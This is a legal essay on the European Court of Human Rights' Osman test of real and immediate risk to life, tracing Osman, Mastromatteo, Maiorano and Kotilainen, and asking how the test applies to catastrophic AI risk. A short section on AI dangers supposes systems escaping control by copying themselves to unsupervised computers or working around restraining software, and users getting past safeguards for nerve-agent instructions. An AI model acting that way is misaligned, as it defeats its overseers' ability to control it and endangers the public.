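# The Osman test of real and immediate risk to life, and whether it fits catastrophic AI risk

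## The right to life and the AI risks in question

The Osman test is a rule of European human rights law about when a state must act to protect someone's life. It is named after the European Court of Human Rights' 1998 judgment in *Osman v. The United Kingdom*. Under the test, a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The Court wrote the rule with the police in mind, and has since applied it to prisons, psychiatric hospitals, army barracks and cases of domestic violence. Some AI researchers now warn that the systems they work on could one day kill very large numbers of people. Whether a government that hears such a warning and does nothing would break the rule depends on how the Court has interpreted "real", "immediate" and "identified",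 which it chose with quite different dangers in mind.

### The Convention and the Court

The right to life in question comes from the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights. Member governments of the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights and democracy, signed the treaty in Rome on 4 November 1950. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and larger. Its 46 members, which include the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine, are all parties to the Convention. Article 59 opens the treaty only to members of the Council of Europe, with a special provision for the European Union to join. The United States and China are not members, so they owe no duties under the Convention and nobody can bring a case against them before the European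 Court of Human Rights.

Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, six months after its exclusion from the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). The Court can still hear complaints about what Russia did or failed to do up to that date, and some of the Court's most important judgments on the right to life concern Russian events.

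Each state must secure the Convention rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction". According to *Questions & Answers*, the European Court of Human Rights' brochure for people thinking of complaining, that usually means everyone on the state's territory, whatever their nationality. The Court can hear complaints only against states, not against private people or companies. If a firm's product kills someone, relatives who go to the Court therefore have to complain about something that public authorities did or failed to do.

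A complaint, which the Court calls an application, can come from a person, a group, a non-governmental organisation or a company. States can also bring cases against each other. The applicant must be a victim, meaning someone whom the violation affected personally and directly. An application cannot object to a law in general because it seems unfair. In cases under Article 2, which protects the right to life, the applicant is often a relative of someone who has died. The Court has also dealt with living applicants who said that the state had left them in danger, such as a group whom the Hungarian authorities had excluded from a witness protection programme. A complaint about harm that has not yet happened is an anticipatory claim. The Court has examined such claims under Article 2 where the applicants persuaded it that the threat to their lives was serious.

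Before applying to the European Court of Human Rights, applicants must raise the substance of their Convention complaint in the national courts, up to the highest one that could provide a remedy. They then have four months from the final national decision to apply. A single judge can reject a hopeless application, and the great majority fail before the government concerned hears of them. Committees of three judges deal with points on which the case law is settled, and Chambers of seven hear most of the rest. A case that raises a serious question about the meaning of the Convention can reach the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose rulings carry the most authority. The Chamber can transfer the case before giving judgment, or a party can request a referral within three months after the judgment, which a panel of five judges must accept. According to the Court's brochure, applicants may wait a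 year for a first examination, although the Court can give priority to someone in imminent physical danger and, in exceptional cases, grant interim measures while the case is pending.

A final judgment binds the state that was party to the case. The Court may order that state to pay the applicant compensation ("just satisfaction"), but it cannot annul a national law or overturn a national court's decision. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their representatives, supervises how states carry out judgments. Its oversight has limits. When Russia left the Convention, it had yet to fully implement 2,129 judgments and decisions against it. Judgments also affect states that were not party to the case. National courts must interpret their own law in a way that gives full effect to Convention rights, and the Court uses individual cases to develop the rules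 for all member states. A ruling about a killing in one country can therefore change what police forces in the other 45 have to do.

### What Article 2 requires

Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The rest of its first paragraph forbids intentional killing, with an exception for death sentences that a court has passed for a crime; later protocols have abolished the death penalty. Under the second paragraph, a death from the use of force does not violate the article if the force was "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape from lawful detention, or to put down a riot or insurrection. In war or a public emergency, states may suspend many Convention rights, but they may suspend this one only for deaths from lawful acts of war.

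Nearly all of that text concerns killing by the state. The Court derived the duty to stop other people from killing, or to prevent fatal accidents, by interpreting the opening sentence. That sentence requires protection, which means more than restraint. The Court also holds that it must read the Convention so as to make its safeguards practical and effective, and a right that applied only against the state's own agents would be of little use to someone whose neighbour has threatened to shoot him.

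*L.C.B. v. The United Kingdom* (1998) is an early European Court of Human Rights statement of the state's duty to protect life. The applicant, who had leukaemia and whose father had served at the nuclear tests on Christmas Island, complained that the state had failed to take measures to protect her. The judges accepted that Article 2 "enjoins" a state to take appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of people within its jurisdiction, as well as to refrain from unlawful killing. She lost on the facts, because nobody could know by then whether her father had received a dangerous dose, and records from the time indicated that radiation had not reached dangerous levels. The case therefore established a duty to protect, but tied it to what the evidence showed.

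Lawyers call a duty of this sort a positive obligation, meaning that the state must act to protect a right as well as not violate it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest by the Court's own lawyers that does not bind the judges, the obligation applies to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake. The cases concern surgery, trains, building sites, school premises, deep-sea diving, a firing range littered with unexploded shells, and a tree that fell on a man at a health resort. The judges have often added that nobody can claim absolute security in every such activity. In Osman, the Court considered the burden on the authorities and said that not every claimed risk to life obliges them to take preventive measures.

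### The operational duty and the framework duty

The operational duty is the duty to take concrete steps to prevent a particular known danger to life. The Osman test is the usual measure of whether a state has breached it. For example, Hélène Renolde's brother hanged himself in July 2000 in his cell at Bois-d'Arcy, near Paris, where he was awaiting trial. She complained that the French authorities had not done what was necessary to protect him, and the Court agreed. As the Council of Europe summarises the case, prisoners with a serious mental disturbance and a recognised risk of suicide need special measures suited to their condition. The duty in this case concerned one man whom the staff had reason to worry about. Because the operational duty is one of effort, a death does not by itself prove a violation if the authorities took appropriate measures.

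The framework duty is the duty to have laws, regulators and procedures that protect life in general, and to make them work. For example, a state must have regulations that compel both public and private hospitals to adopt proper measures to protect their patients' lives, and it must supervise the hospitals and enforce the regulations. This duty exists even if no official knows that a particular patient is in danger. Where the rules and supervision are adequate, one doctor's error of judgment does not put the state in breach. Where the rules have a gap, the applicant must show that it worked to the patient's detriment. The Court requires more specific regulation for dangerous activities, which are those that by their nature can put life at risk. The rules must govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and the Court gives particular weight to the public's right to information.

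*Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Stoyanova, 2023) treats regulation and operational measures as separate obligations, but some cases seem to involve both. Mudslides had come down near the Russian town of Tyrnauz every year since 1937. In July 2000 a large one devastated the town, and residents complained that the authorities had ignored warnings, told nobody and had no working policy for evacuation or relief. The Court found a violation of Article 2. The missing evacuation policy seems to be a defect in the regulatory framework, while ignoring a warning about that summer's mudslide seems closer to a failure to act on a particular danger. How judges separate the two in practice has to be worked out from the cases. Article 2 also requires states to investigate deaths, but that obligation applies after the event and is less help in deciding what a government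 must do beforehand.

### The dangers from AI

The systems at issue are frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They can answer questions on almost any subject, write and run computer programs, and carry out long series of steps on a computer with little human help. This report covers three ways such a system could lead to a large number of deaths.

Mass-casualty misuse means that a person uses an AI system to kill many people. Someone who wants to release a pathogen or a poison gas may lack the scientific training, and a capable system could supply the missing knowledge or find the errors in a procedure that keeps failing. The intention is still human and the crime is not new, but more people could commit it.

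Loss of control means that an AI system does harmful things that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and that they cannot stop or correct it in time. For instance, it might copy itself to computers its operators do not supervise, or work around the software meant to restrain it. Such harm need not involve a criminal, so it fits awkwardly into a body of law whose leading cases mostly do.

Critical infrastructure includes the services that keep people alive, such as electricity, water, hospitals and emergency communications. An AI system could find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs these services, perhaps faster than engineers could fix them. People would die indirectly, when a hospital lost power or a city lost its clean water. A human attacker could direct such an attack, or a system out of its operators' control could carry it out, so this danger overlaps with misuse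 and with loss of control.

For legal purposes, how specific a risk is may matter more than its route. Suppose a regulator has test results showing that a particular system, which a named company offers to the public, gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and that users have already found a way past its safeguards. Officials know the source of the danger and can contact the company, and if they have the legal power they can order it to withdraw the system. Now suppose the regulator has only a survey in which experts give some probability that AI will cause mass death in the coming decades. The experts may be right, and their estimates, which vary widely, may still be alarming, but the survey does not identify any system, date, method or group of victims. This second case is diffuse catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death where nobody can specify the probability,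 date, route or victims in advance.

Prison staff face a similar difference between knowing that some prisoners kill themselves every year and knowing that a particular prisoner has tried to. Many real situations with AI would fall in between. For example, tests might suggest that every system above a certain level of ability has the same dangerous weakness, but nobody has yet exploited it.

### Four questions for every case

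In cases about violent husbands, prisoners on leave and hillsides above a town, the Court has asked much the same things: how likely death was, how soon it might happen, whose life was in danger, and what the state could have done. It judges these by what the authorities knew or ought to have known when they could still have acted. The European Court of Human Rights guide notes the judges' caution about hindsight, which is sensible because even a vague warning tends to look precise after a death.

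The word "real" concerns how likely the risk is. In ordinary speech a real risk can still be improbable, and a government may worry more about a small chance of a disaster than an even chance of a minor accident. Judges therefore need some idea of how low the probability can be before the duty no longer applies. They also need to decide what counts as evidence of that probability, whether that is a threat, a psychiatrist's notes, an engineer's report or a forecast.

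The word "immediate" could refer to the time left before the harm, or to a danger that already exists and could turn into harm at any moment. A gunman at the front door is an immediate danger on either reading. But a man who has beaten his wife for years might kill her tonight, next spring or never, and if the police wait until the date is clear, they will probably be too late.

In its classic wording, the test also limits its protection to "an identified individual or individuals". A threatened witness, who has a name and a home address, fits that description. The authorities could not list tomorrow's passengers on a railway line or the pupils a gunman might find in a school corridor, though these people are just as certain to exist. It matters a good deal whether the test can be met by identifying a group, a place or a whole population instead of named people.

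The remaining part of the test concerns measures within the authorities' powers which, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk. This raises the questions of whether the law allowed the measure, whether it was a fair use of limited staff and money, and whether it would have made any difference. Preventing a death tends to involve restricting somebody, by detaining a suspect, searching a house or closing a business, and the Court expects the police to respect the rights to liberty and private life while they protect other people. Stoyanova wrote her book during the Covid-19 pandemic, when states restricted everyone in the name of protection from "known, unknown, or unknowable risks". She found it disturbing that asking for a debate about the limits of state power had come to seem unscientific and uncompassionate.

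## Osman v United Kingdom: the test and the limit on burdens

London police officers first heard about Paul Paget-Lewis a year before he killed Ali Osman, and the main question in the case was how much they should have understood from what they heard. British courts never established the facts, because Paget-Lewis pleaded guilty, the coroner did not hold a full inquest, and the Court of Appeal stopped the family's lawsuit against the police before trial. The account in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) therefore relies partly on findings by the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the Court did.

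### What the school and the police knew

In 1986 the headmaster of Homerton House School noticed that a teacher, Paget-Lewis, had become attached to Ahmet Osman, a pupil of about 14. Paget-Lewis gave Ahmet money and presents and photographed him. He also followed Ahmet's friend Leslie Green home and spread sexual rumours about him. In March 1987 a deputy head, Kenneth Perkins, interviewed Paget-Lewis, found him irrational and suggested that he see a psychiatrist. The headmaster met a police constable four times that month. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared near the school, somebody stole their files from the school office, and in April Paget-Lewis changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. On 4 May the headmaster spoke to two detectives. They later did not remember hearing about the graffiti or the files, but the Court accepted that the police knew about all of this by that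 date.

The education authority's psychiatrist saw Paget-Lewis three times in May and June, found personality problems but no mental illness, and eventually urged that he be transferred. The authority suspended him, reprimanded him, and in August let him teach at other schools. Between May and November 1987 the Osmans reported attacks on their property: a brick through the window, burst tyres, a smashed windscreen, engine oil and paraffin outside the house, and superglue in the front door lock.

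On 7 December Paget-Lewis drove into a van in which Leslie Green was a passenger. The van's driver told the police that Paget-Lewis had said he would be "doing life" in a few months. A week later Paget-Lewis told education officials that he blamed Perkins for his troubles. According to their notes, he said he would not do a "Hungerford" in a school but would see Perkins at home. He was referring to the massacre that year in which a gunman killed sixteen people. The detective sergeant on the case wrote that no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to the graffiti or the vandalism, although nobody doubted that he was responsible. On 17 December officers went to his house to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was out teaching at a school where the police did not know he worked.

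In January 1988 the police put Paget-Lewis's name on their national computer, and the Commission found that they took no other active steps to trace him. Over the next weeks he spent some time at home, where he still received mail, and some driving around England in hired cars. He also stole a shotgun near Leeds, which the local police had no reason to connect with him. On the night of 7 March he held the Osmans at gunpoint, made Ali and Ahmet kneel in their kitchen, and shot them both. Ali died and Ahmet survived with serious wounds. Paget-Lewis then drove to Perkins's house, wounded him and killed his son. When officers arrested him the next morning, he asked why they had not stopped him, saying he had given them all the warning signs.

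### The test in paragraph 116

The government accepted that Article 2 could oblige the police to protect one person from another, but only if the authorities knew of a real, direct and immediate threat and had assumed responsibility for the person's safety. It argued that the family also had to show that the authorities' failure amounted to "gross dereliction or wilful disregard" of duty, and that taking the missing step would probably have prevented the attack.

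The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or should have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" from a third party's crimes, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers that "might have been expected to avoid that risk".

This formula has six elements. The applicant must prove that officials knew of the risk or ought to have known of it. The risk must be both real and immediate. The Court defined neither word, and Stoyanova (2020), in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, noted that the Court had still not explained them in any depth. The threatened person must be identified. The authorities must have had measures available within their legal powers, which for the British police included arrest on reasonable suspicion and, under the Mental Health Act 1983, taking a person who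 seemed mentally disordered from a public place to a place of safety for up to 72 hours. Finally, those measures must have been reasonable and must be ones that might have worked. The word "might" left the family with less to prove than the government's version did.

A few lines later the Court put the test more briefly. If officials knew or should have known that life was at real and immediate risk, an applicant need only prove that they fell short of "all that could be reasonably expected of them" in trying to avert the danger. This version does not mention an identified individual, an omission that later became useful in cases where nobody could have named the victim in advance. Despite the word "all", one missed step does not automatically amount to a violation, because states may choose among reasonable means of protection, as Stoyanova explains in her 2023 book.

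The Court rejected the government's standard of gross negligence or wilful disregard because it thought so rigid a standard incompatible with Article 1 of the Convention, which obliges states to secure Convention rights, and with the need to protect those rights practically and effectively. It also relied on the fundamental nature of the right to life. Under the government's standard, officers who carelessly overlooked an obvious danger would not have put the state in breach unless their carelessness was extreme. The Court's standard is close to ordinary negligence. The Court also left out the government's requirement that the authorities have assumed responsibility for the victim, so a stranger whom the police have promised nothing can still rely on the duty.

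### Why the family lost

The Court set a test more generous to applicants than the government wanted, but found by 17 votes to 3 that the police had met it. The family had not shown any "decisive stage" at which the police knew or ought to have known that the Osmans' lives were at real and immediate risk.

By May 1987 officers knew that a teacher, Paget-Lewis, had a disturbing attachment to a boy, but nobody had suggested that the boy's life was in danger. Only Perkins had concluded that Paget-Lewis was behind the graffiti and the theft, and Paget-Lewis denied it. The judges therefore thought it reasonable for the police to leave the matter to the school. They also thought it unreasonable to expect the police to recognise that Paget-Lewis was dangerous when a psychiatrist had interviewed him three times and had not done so. None of the vandalism threatened life, and no evidence tied Paget-Lewis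 to it.

The Court thought Paget-Lewis's threats were cryptic and more likely to concern Perkins or Leslie Green than the Osmans. This mattered because the test requires a risk to an identified individual. A remark about seeing Perkins at home gave the police some notice of a danger to Perkins, but the judges did not accept it as notice of a danger to the Osmans. The Perkins family had not brought the case, so the Court did not have to decide whether the police should have done more for them.

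The Osmans listed measures that the police had missed: searching Paget-Lewis's home, detaining him under the Mental Health Act, and looking for him properly after he disappeared. The Court was not persuaded that these measures "would in fact" have neutralised the threat, or that a British court would have convicted or detained him on the evidence. This is a stricter standard than the one the Court had set five paragraphs earlier, that measures "might have been expected" to avoid the risk. The Court also accepted that the police had reasonably believed they lacked grounds for arrest "at relevant times". That is hard to reconcile with the events of 17 December, when officers thought they had enough suspicion to arrest him at his house.

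Judge De Meyer, joined by judges Lopes Rocha and Casadevall, read the same events differently. He thought the police could have had hardly any doubt from December 1987 that more serious harm was coming, and should have taken Paget-Lewis into custody so that he could receive proper care. He was surprised that they could not catch a man who was travelling in hired cars and having accidents in them. Lopes Rocha added that the police's professional experience entitled people to expect more caution. Neither judge criticised the six elements as such, though Lopes Rocha spoke of a likelihood that Paget-Lewis would act aggressively, which is less than a real and immediate risk to life. The Commission had also found no violation of Article 2, by a closer vote of ten to seven.

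The Court did find for the family on another point, holding unanimously that the Court of Appeal had denied them access to a court by dismissing their negligence claim on public policy grounds without weighing its merits. The Court awarded the two applicants £10,000 each.

### What the authorities ought to have known

Judges have to infer a state's knowledge from what its officials heard, wrote and did. Actual knowledge means that officials were aware of the risk. If they were unaware of it but should have known, Stoyanova calls this putative knowledge, while other lawyers call it imputed or constructive knowledge. She finds that the Court often does not say whether it has established actual or putative knowledge.

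She also finds three possible meanings of "ought to have known". Judges could ask whether the harm was scientifically foreseeable at the time. This is demanding, because officials may have to keep up with research that nobody has brought to them, and it is unfair if the research was inconclusive. Judges could instead ask what officials would have realised had they made the inquiries they were obliged to make, but this assumes a duty to inquire, which must be reasonable to impose. Or judges could look only at the information that officials actually had, which is easiest on the state. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque warned in a later case that a state could then use its own failure to inquire as an excuse.

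In Osman the Court mostly looked at the information officers had. It judged their decision not to investigate the graffiti by "the state of their knowledge at that time", although an investigation might have improved that knowledge. When it dealt with the missing police records, it came closer to asking what diligent officers would have found. It reasoned that better records would not have exposed the danger sooner, because the detective sergeant reviewed the whole file in December and even then saw no threat to the Osmans' lives. This argument is weaker than it looks because it treats one officer's failure to see the danger as evidence that there was little to see.

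Other judgments have gone further. In *Talpis v. Italy* (2017), a domestic violence case, the majority held that the authorities should have assessed the risk to the victim, and Judge Spano objected that the majority was inferring knowledge from the police's passivity. In *Brincat v. Malta* (2014), the Court relied on the scientific research then available on asbestos. After a child drowned in a pit at a Turkish building site, the government argued that work had only recently begun, and the Court replied that officials could be assumed to know of the site because they had issued the building permit.

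The asbestos and building-site cases concerned general regulation. For the operational duty, Stoyanova concludes that awareness of a general pattern is not enough. Her example is the murder of a lawyer for a pro-Kurdish party in Turkey, at a time when unknown killers were murdering people like him. The Court found no violation because the authorities did not know that he himself was at risk. Two dissenting judges thought the authorities had a duty to assess the climate of terror and draw conclusions about whom it threatened.

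Under any of these meanings, judges must avoid hindsight and ignore what came out after the death. After the shootings in Osman, Paget-Lewis claimed that he had told a constable he was in danger of doing something criminally insane, and an education official recalled that Paget-Lewis had threatened "a sort of Hungerford". The Commission therefore gave little weight to Paget-Lewis's claim and preferred the notes made at the meeting to the official's later memory. De Meyer, by contrast, accepted the point of Paget-Lewis's question to the arresting officers, writing "He was right." But Paget-Lewis asked that question knowing which of his warning signs had been serious, which the police did not know in December 1987.

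The applicant normally has to prove what the authorities knew. The Court relaxes this requirement where only officials could have the information, as it did in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip. It did not do so for the Osmans, despite the police's poor record-keeping.

### The limit on burdens

The Court did not want the duty to impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities", because policing modern societies is difficult, human conduct is unpredictable, and the police have to make choices about priorities and resources. It also pointed to suspects' rights to liberty and private life. These rights limit the police differently from a lack of resources, since more money would let them watch more people but would not entitle them to lock up someone against whom they have no evidence.

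When the Court turned to the facts, it relied on unpredictability and suspects' rights. It did not find that protecting the Osmans would have cost too much or drawn officers away from more urgent work, so the case is poor authority for excusing a state because of expense.

Later judgments have applied the limit well beyond policing. The Court invoked it over the Turkish rubbish tip, the Tyrnauz mudslides and sexual abuse in Irish schools, sometimes calling the burden "excessive" rather than "impossible or disproportionate". According to Stoyanova, the Court has never said whether these words differ in meaning from "reasonable", and they all seem to express the same concern with budgets, practical obstacles and competing public interests. The Court has also adjusted the limit according to how much warning the state had. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011) it said that "the more predictable a hazard,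 the greater the obligation to protect against it". In *Nencheva v. Bulgaria* (2013), where disabled children in an institution died one after another over a winter, it stressed that the deaths were not sudden and that the authorities had been able to respond.

A light burden on the state can also help an applicant whose case is otherwise weak. Divers who had worked in the North Sea complained that Norway let diving companies keep their decompression tables, which set how fast divers should surface, secret for commercial reasons. The Court found against Norway although it could say only that disclosure might "conceivably have helped" to end the use of dangerous tables sooner. Stoyanova explains this by arguing that ordering companies to disclose the tables would have been far from an unreasonable burden.

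The limit on burdens could affect when the duty arises, or only what it requires. If the burden of acting can prevent the duty from arising, officials who know of a deadly threat could defend doing nothing at all, whereas if it affects only the content of the duty, they must do something, even if they only give a warning or make a phone call. The Court's wording supports a role for the burden at both points. It said that the obligation must not be too burdensome and that "accordingly" not every claimed risk requires action, which makes the burden a reason for limiting the duty to real and immediate risks. Stoyanova similarly explains that an identified victim is required because it would be unreasonable to expect special protective measures for an indeterminate group.

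The better reading is that the Court took the burden into account when it set the threshold, and that judges should not weigh it again when deciding whether a known, real and immediate risk triggers the duty. The word "reasonably" in the test qualifies the measures, not the risk. In practice, it is harder to keep the burden out of the threshold, because constant vigilance costs money. A court that asks whether officials ought to have discovered a danger must also decide how much searching was reasonable, so the burden can affect whether the duty arises.

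Critics can fairly say that such a loose limit lets courts excuse inaction. Stoyanova herself complains that the Court often mentions reasonableness only in passing at the end of a judgment, lists factors without saying how much each matters, and can treat any consideration as relevant or ignore it. Governments can also change their view of policing to suit the case. De Meyer noted that in *McLeod v. the United Kingdom*, a few months before the Osman judgment, the government's representative argued that it was "much more desirable" to prevent disorder or crime than to wait for it to develop.

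Stoyanova replies that an unlimited duty would push states towards pre-emptive action against anyone who seemed dangerous, and that a society has to accept some risk. Overprotection can itself breach the Convention. In *T.P. and K.M. v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the authorities took a child into care, and the Court found that separating mother and daughter had violated the rights of both.

This is a good reason to have a limit, but it does not excuse courts from explaining how they apply it. A government that pleads an excessive burden should have to say which measure was too expensive, or whose rights it would have infringed. In Osman, the suspect's rights explain why the police did not detain Paget-Lewis indefinitely on a colleague's suspicions, but not why they failed to arrest him in the eleven weeks after 17 December, when they had already decided to do so and he was sometimes at home.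 Going back to his house would have required no new power and very little money.

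## Mastromatteo and Kotilainen: victims who could not be named in advance

The classic Osman test protects an identified individual, but many victims of violence have no earlier connection with their killer that the police could have noticed. Four years after Osman, the Court had to decide whether Article 2 also protected such victims.

### A driver whom the robbers happened to meet

On 8 November 1989 three men robbed an Italian bank and could not find their getaway driver. They ran off with the police behind them and tried to seize a car driven by a man named Mastromatteo. He seems to have accelerated to get away, and one of the robbers, M.R., shot him at point-blank range.

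M.R. was serving more than fifteen years for attempted murder, armed robbery and other offences, and the appeal court that convicted him in 1987 had considered him a danger to society. In October 1989 a judge granted him two days' leave, his first, because the prison authorities were satisfied with his behaviour and his willingness to reintegrate. He did not return. Another robber, G.M., was on day release, which let him work in Milan and return to prison in the evenings. The missing driver, A.C., had absconded in September from leave granted by the same judge.

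In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the victim's father complained that Italy had let dangerous men out of prison. The Grand Chamber distinguished his complaint from the one in Osman, which concerned the personal protection of people whom the authorities could identify beforehand as targets. His concerned "general protection to society" against people serving prison sentences for violent crimes. The Grand Chamber then quoted the shorter version of the Osman test and applied it to a risk to "members of the public at large". The risk still had to be real and immediate, but the authorities no longer had to be able to identify the potential victims, as long as they knew who posed the danger.

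The Court first asked whether the leave system was acceptable. A prisoner had to serve a minimum period, behave well, show a genuine wish to take part in rehabilitation and present no danger to society, and the judge deciding on leave had to consult the prison authorities. The Court thought these safeguards sufficient and found that the government's statistics supported this view. In each year between 1991 and 2001, no more than 1.12% of prisoners on leave and fewer than 2% of those on day release absconded. The share who lost their day release for committing an offence was 0.26% in 1999, 0.71% in 2000 and 0.12% in 2001.

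These figures are weaker evidence than the Court took them to be. They all date from after the killing. M.R. was on prison leave, for which the government supplied only a rate of absconding and no rate of offending. Still, the Court accepted that a few prisoners will commit crimes under a worthwhile scheme, and it did not treat that small, predictable rate of harm as a breach of Article 2.

On the individual decisions, the Court acknowledged that Mastromatteo would not have died as he did if M.R. and G.M. had been in their cells, but held that this alone did not make the state responsible. It found that nothing in the prison reports had alerted the judges to a real and immediate threat to life. A.C.'s disappearance did not call for special caution with M.R., since nobody had reason to foresee that the two would plan a crime together. The Court unanimously found no violation on this point.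 Its treatment of the police is the weakest part of the judgment. M.R. was missing for five days, yet the Court said, without explaining why, that it saw no reason to hold the police liable even if they could have done more to find him and A.C.

Judge Bonello voted with the others on this point "without any enthusiasm". He thought a state that releases a violent prisoner early should have to justify its decision, instead of leaving the victim's family to discredit it. He also wanted Italy to compensate such victims without proof of fault, because everyone benefits from rehabilitation while a few people suffer when it fails. A French court had ordered the state to compensate a bank robbed by prisoners on temporary release, and Bonello found it distressing that a bank's money had received more sympathy than a man's life. The other sixteen judges held that Article 2 does not require compensation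 without fault.

### The warnings about Angelo Izzo

Italy lost a case about the same system seven years later. Angelo Izzo was serving a life sentence for crimes committed in 1975. He and two accomplices had abducted and abused two women and hidden them in the boot of a car, believing both were dead. One survived. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Maiorano et autres c. Italie* (2009), he took a prison officer hostage during an escape attempt in 1977, and in 1993 he failed to return from leave and was found in France with a pistol and false papers.

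Prison staff nevertheless reported that he had become more humane and had renounced his past. In November 2004 a court in Palermo granted him day release to work for an association in Campobasso that helped disadvantaged young people and former prisoners. The court did not mention in its reasons that a year earlier, while he was on leave, police had found him in a hotel room with a young man who had a criminal record, in breach of his conditions.

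In December 2004 an informant told a prosecutor that Izzo had asked him to murder the president of the Campobasso court that supervised sentences. The police protected the president, tapped Izzo's phones and followed him. They learned that he was meeting repeat offenders, breaking the conditions of his release and expecting large sums of money. They also learned that an associate had bought a shovel at his request, although neither man owned any land. Nobody told the court that could have sent him back to prison. In April 2005 Izzo killed Maria Carmela Linciano and Valentina Maiorano, the wife and daughter of a man he had met in prison.

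The women had trusted Izzo, and the Court accepted that the authorities could not have identified them as targets. It treated the case as one about the duty to protect the public in general. It unanimously found a violation because the Palermo court had released Izzo despite his record and the Campobasso authorities had not told the judges what they had learned. Prosecutors said their investigation was secret, but the Court replied that finding out whether Izzo was committing crimes could not take priority over protecting the public from him.

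The informant's warning named a different victim, as Paget-Lewis's remark about Perkins had. This weakened the family's case in Osman but helped the relatives in Maiorano, because the duty there was owed to the public at large, and evidence that a man may kill one person is also evidence that he is dangerous to others.

The Italian government argued that the possibility of a murderer killing again could not be enough, or no murderer could ever be rehabilitated. The Court's reasoning is consistent with that argument, since it relied on much more than the old conviction. The Court again approved the system as a whole and called the new statistics reassuring, as the proportion of prisoners who lost their day release for committing an offence never exceeded 0.36% between 2004 and 2007. But it did not accept that good figures for the scheme excused a careless decision within it.

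Maiorano is less clear about how dangerous Izzo had to appear. The Court repeated that the risk must be real and immediate, but in assessing the facts it relied on material suggesting that he could be socially dangerous. It did not expressly say that he had posed a real and immediate risk to life.

Later cases extended general protection beyond prisons. In a Ukrainian case of 2012, an off-duty policeman shot two people with a gun his force had issued in breach of its own rules. In *Bljakaj v. Croatia* (2014), a mentally disturbed man with a history of violence wounded his wife and killed her lawyer after the police had had him under their control earlier that day. The Court found that he had posed a real and imminent risk, although nobody could have identified the lawyer as a potential victim. In Britain, the Court of Appeal cited *Maiorano* in *Sarjantson*, a 2013 case about a group attack.

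### The student at Kauhajoki

In all of these cases, the killer was a prisoner, a state employee or someone the police had recently had under their control. The killer in the European Court of Human Rights' *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), by contrast, was a 22-year-old student at a vocational school in Kauhajoki who held a gun licence. A detective chief inspector had interviewed him and granted the licence in August 2008. The police did not know that he had falsely claimed to have practised shooting with his father's weapon, that he was receiving treatment for severe depression, or that the army had discharged him over his mental health. In 2002 he had planned a school shooting, and a police department in another part of the country had heard about it.

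On Friday 19 September 2008 a member of the public found videos online in which the student fired a gun at a shooting range, along with pictures of him holding a handgun and English texts about war and dying. Several police officers watched the videos and found that he belonged to an online community named after a documentary about the Columbine school massacre, which he had called "entertainment at its best". Some thought his clothes and gestures imitated a gunman who had attacked another Finnish school less than a year before, and began to suspect he might do the same. The chief inspector was off duty, but his replacement agreed to let them seize the gun temporarily. When they went to collect it about ten minutes later, the student had left for the weekend.

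The chief inspector took over the matter on Monday. He looked at the material himself and called the student in for an interview of about 15 minutes. The student said that the English texts were song lyrics. The inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the gun. At 10.42 the next morning the student opened fire at the school. He killed nine students and a teacher, and then himself.

A Finnish appeal court later convicted the inspector of negligently breaching his official duties and punished him with a warning. Finnish law allowed the police to seize a gun as a precaution if its owner had behaved disturbingly in connection with it, even if nobody suspected a crime, and the court held that the inspector had no discretion to let the student keep his gun. But it acquitted the inspector of grossly negligent homicide, because he had no concrete grounds to foresee the killings. The court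 thought that the student might have decided to carry out the attack only after the interview.

### No real and immediate risk, but a breach

Nineteen relatives complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which divided the question into two steps. It first applied the Osman test and agreed with the Finnish courts that the police had no reason to know of a real and immediate risk to life. The postings contained no threats, specific or otherwise, and the judges saw a substantial difference between cryptic material online and the indiscriminate killing of people at a particular place. Nobody could have named the victims in advance in Bljakaj either, but there the Croatian authorities knew that the man was a real and immediate danger.

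The relatives argued that the police should have obtained the student's medical and military records. The Court replied that access to health data cannot be routine, since it could discourage people from seeking treatment. It also did not consider the lack of nationwide sharing of information about old threats a defect in the regulatory framework. It therefore judged the police only on what they had learned that weekend.

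However, the Court went on to say that the use of firearms is a dangerous activity, and that its high risk places a special duty of diligence on the authorities who decide who may lawfully possess a gun. They must intervene when they learn of facts that raise concrete suspicions about whether a gun owner still meets the requirements. The postings raised such suspicions, and seizing the gun was a reasonable precaution. By six votes to one, the Court held that Finland had violated Article 2 by not seizing it.

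The two steps require different kinds of knowledge. For the duty of diligence, the police need only have reason to doubt that a particular person is fit to have a particular dangerous object. An officer can easily have such doubts without knowing of a real and immediate risk, because they don't require him to predict what the person will do.

Three facts made the duty apply at Kauhajoki. The object was a firearm, so any misuse could be fatal. The police already had concrete information about this student and had decided to look into it. Seizing the gun would also have imposed little burden, because the police had the power to do it, the threshold for using that power was low, and the Court thought that a seizure would not have significantly interfered with competing rights. The earlier decision to take the gun on Friday shows that seizure was a practical option the officers had considered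 at the time, which weakens some of the criticism that the judgment relied on hindsight.

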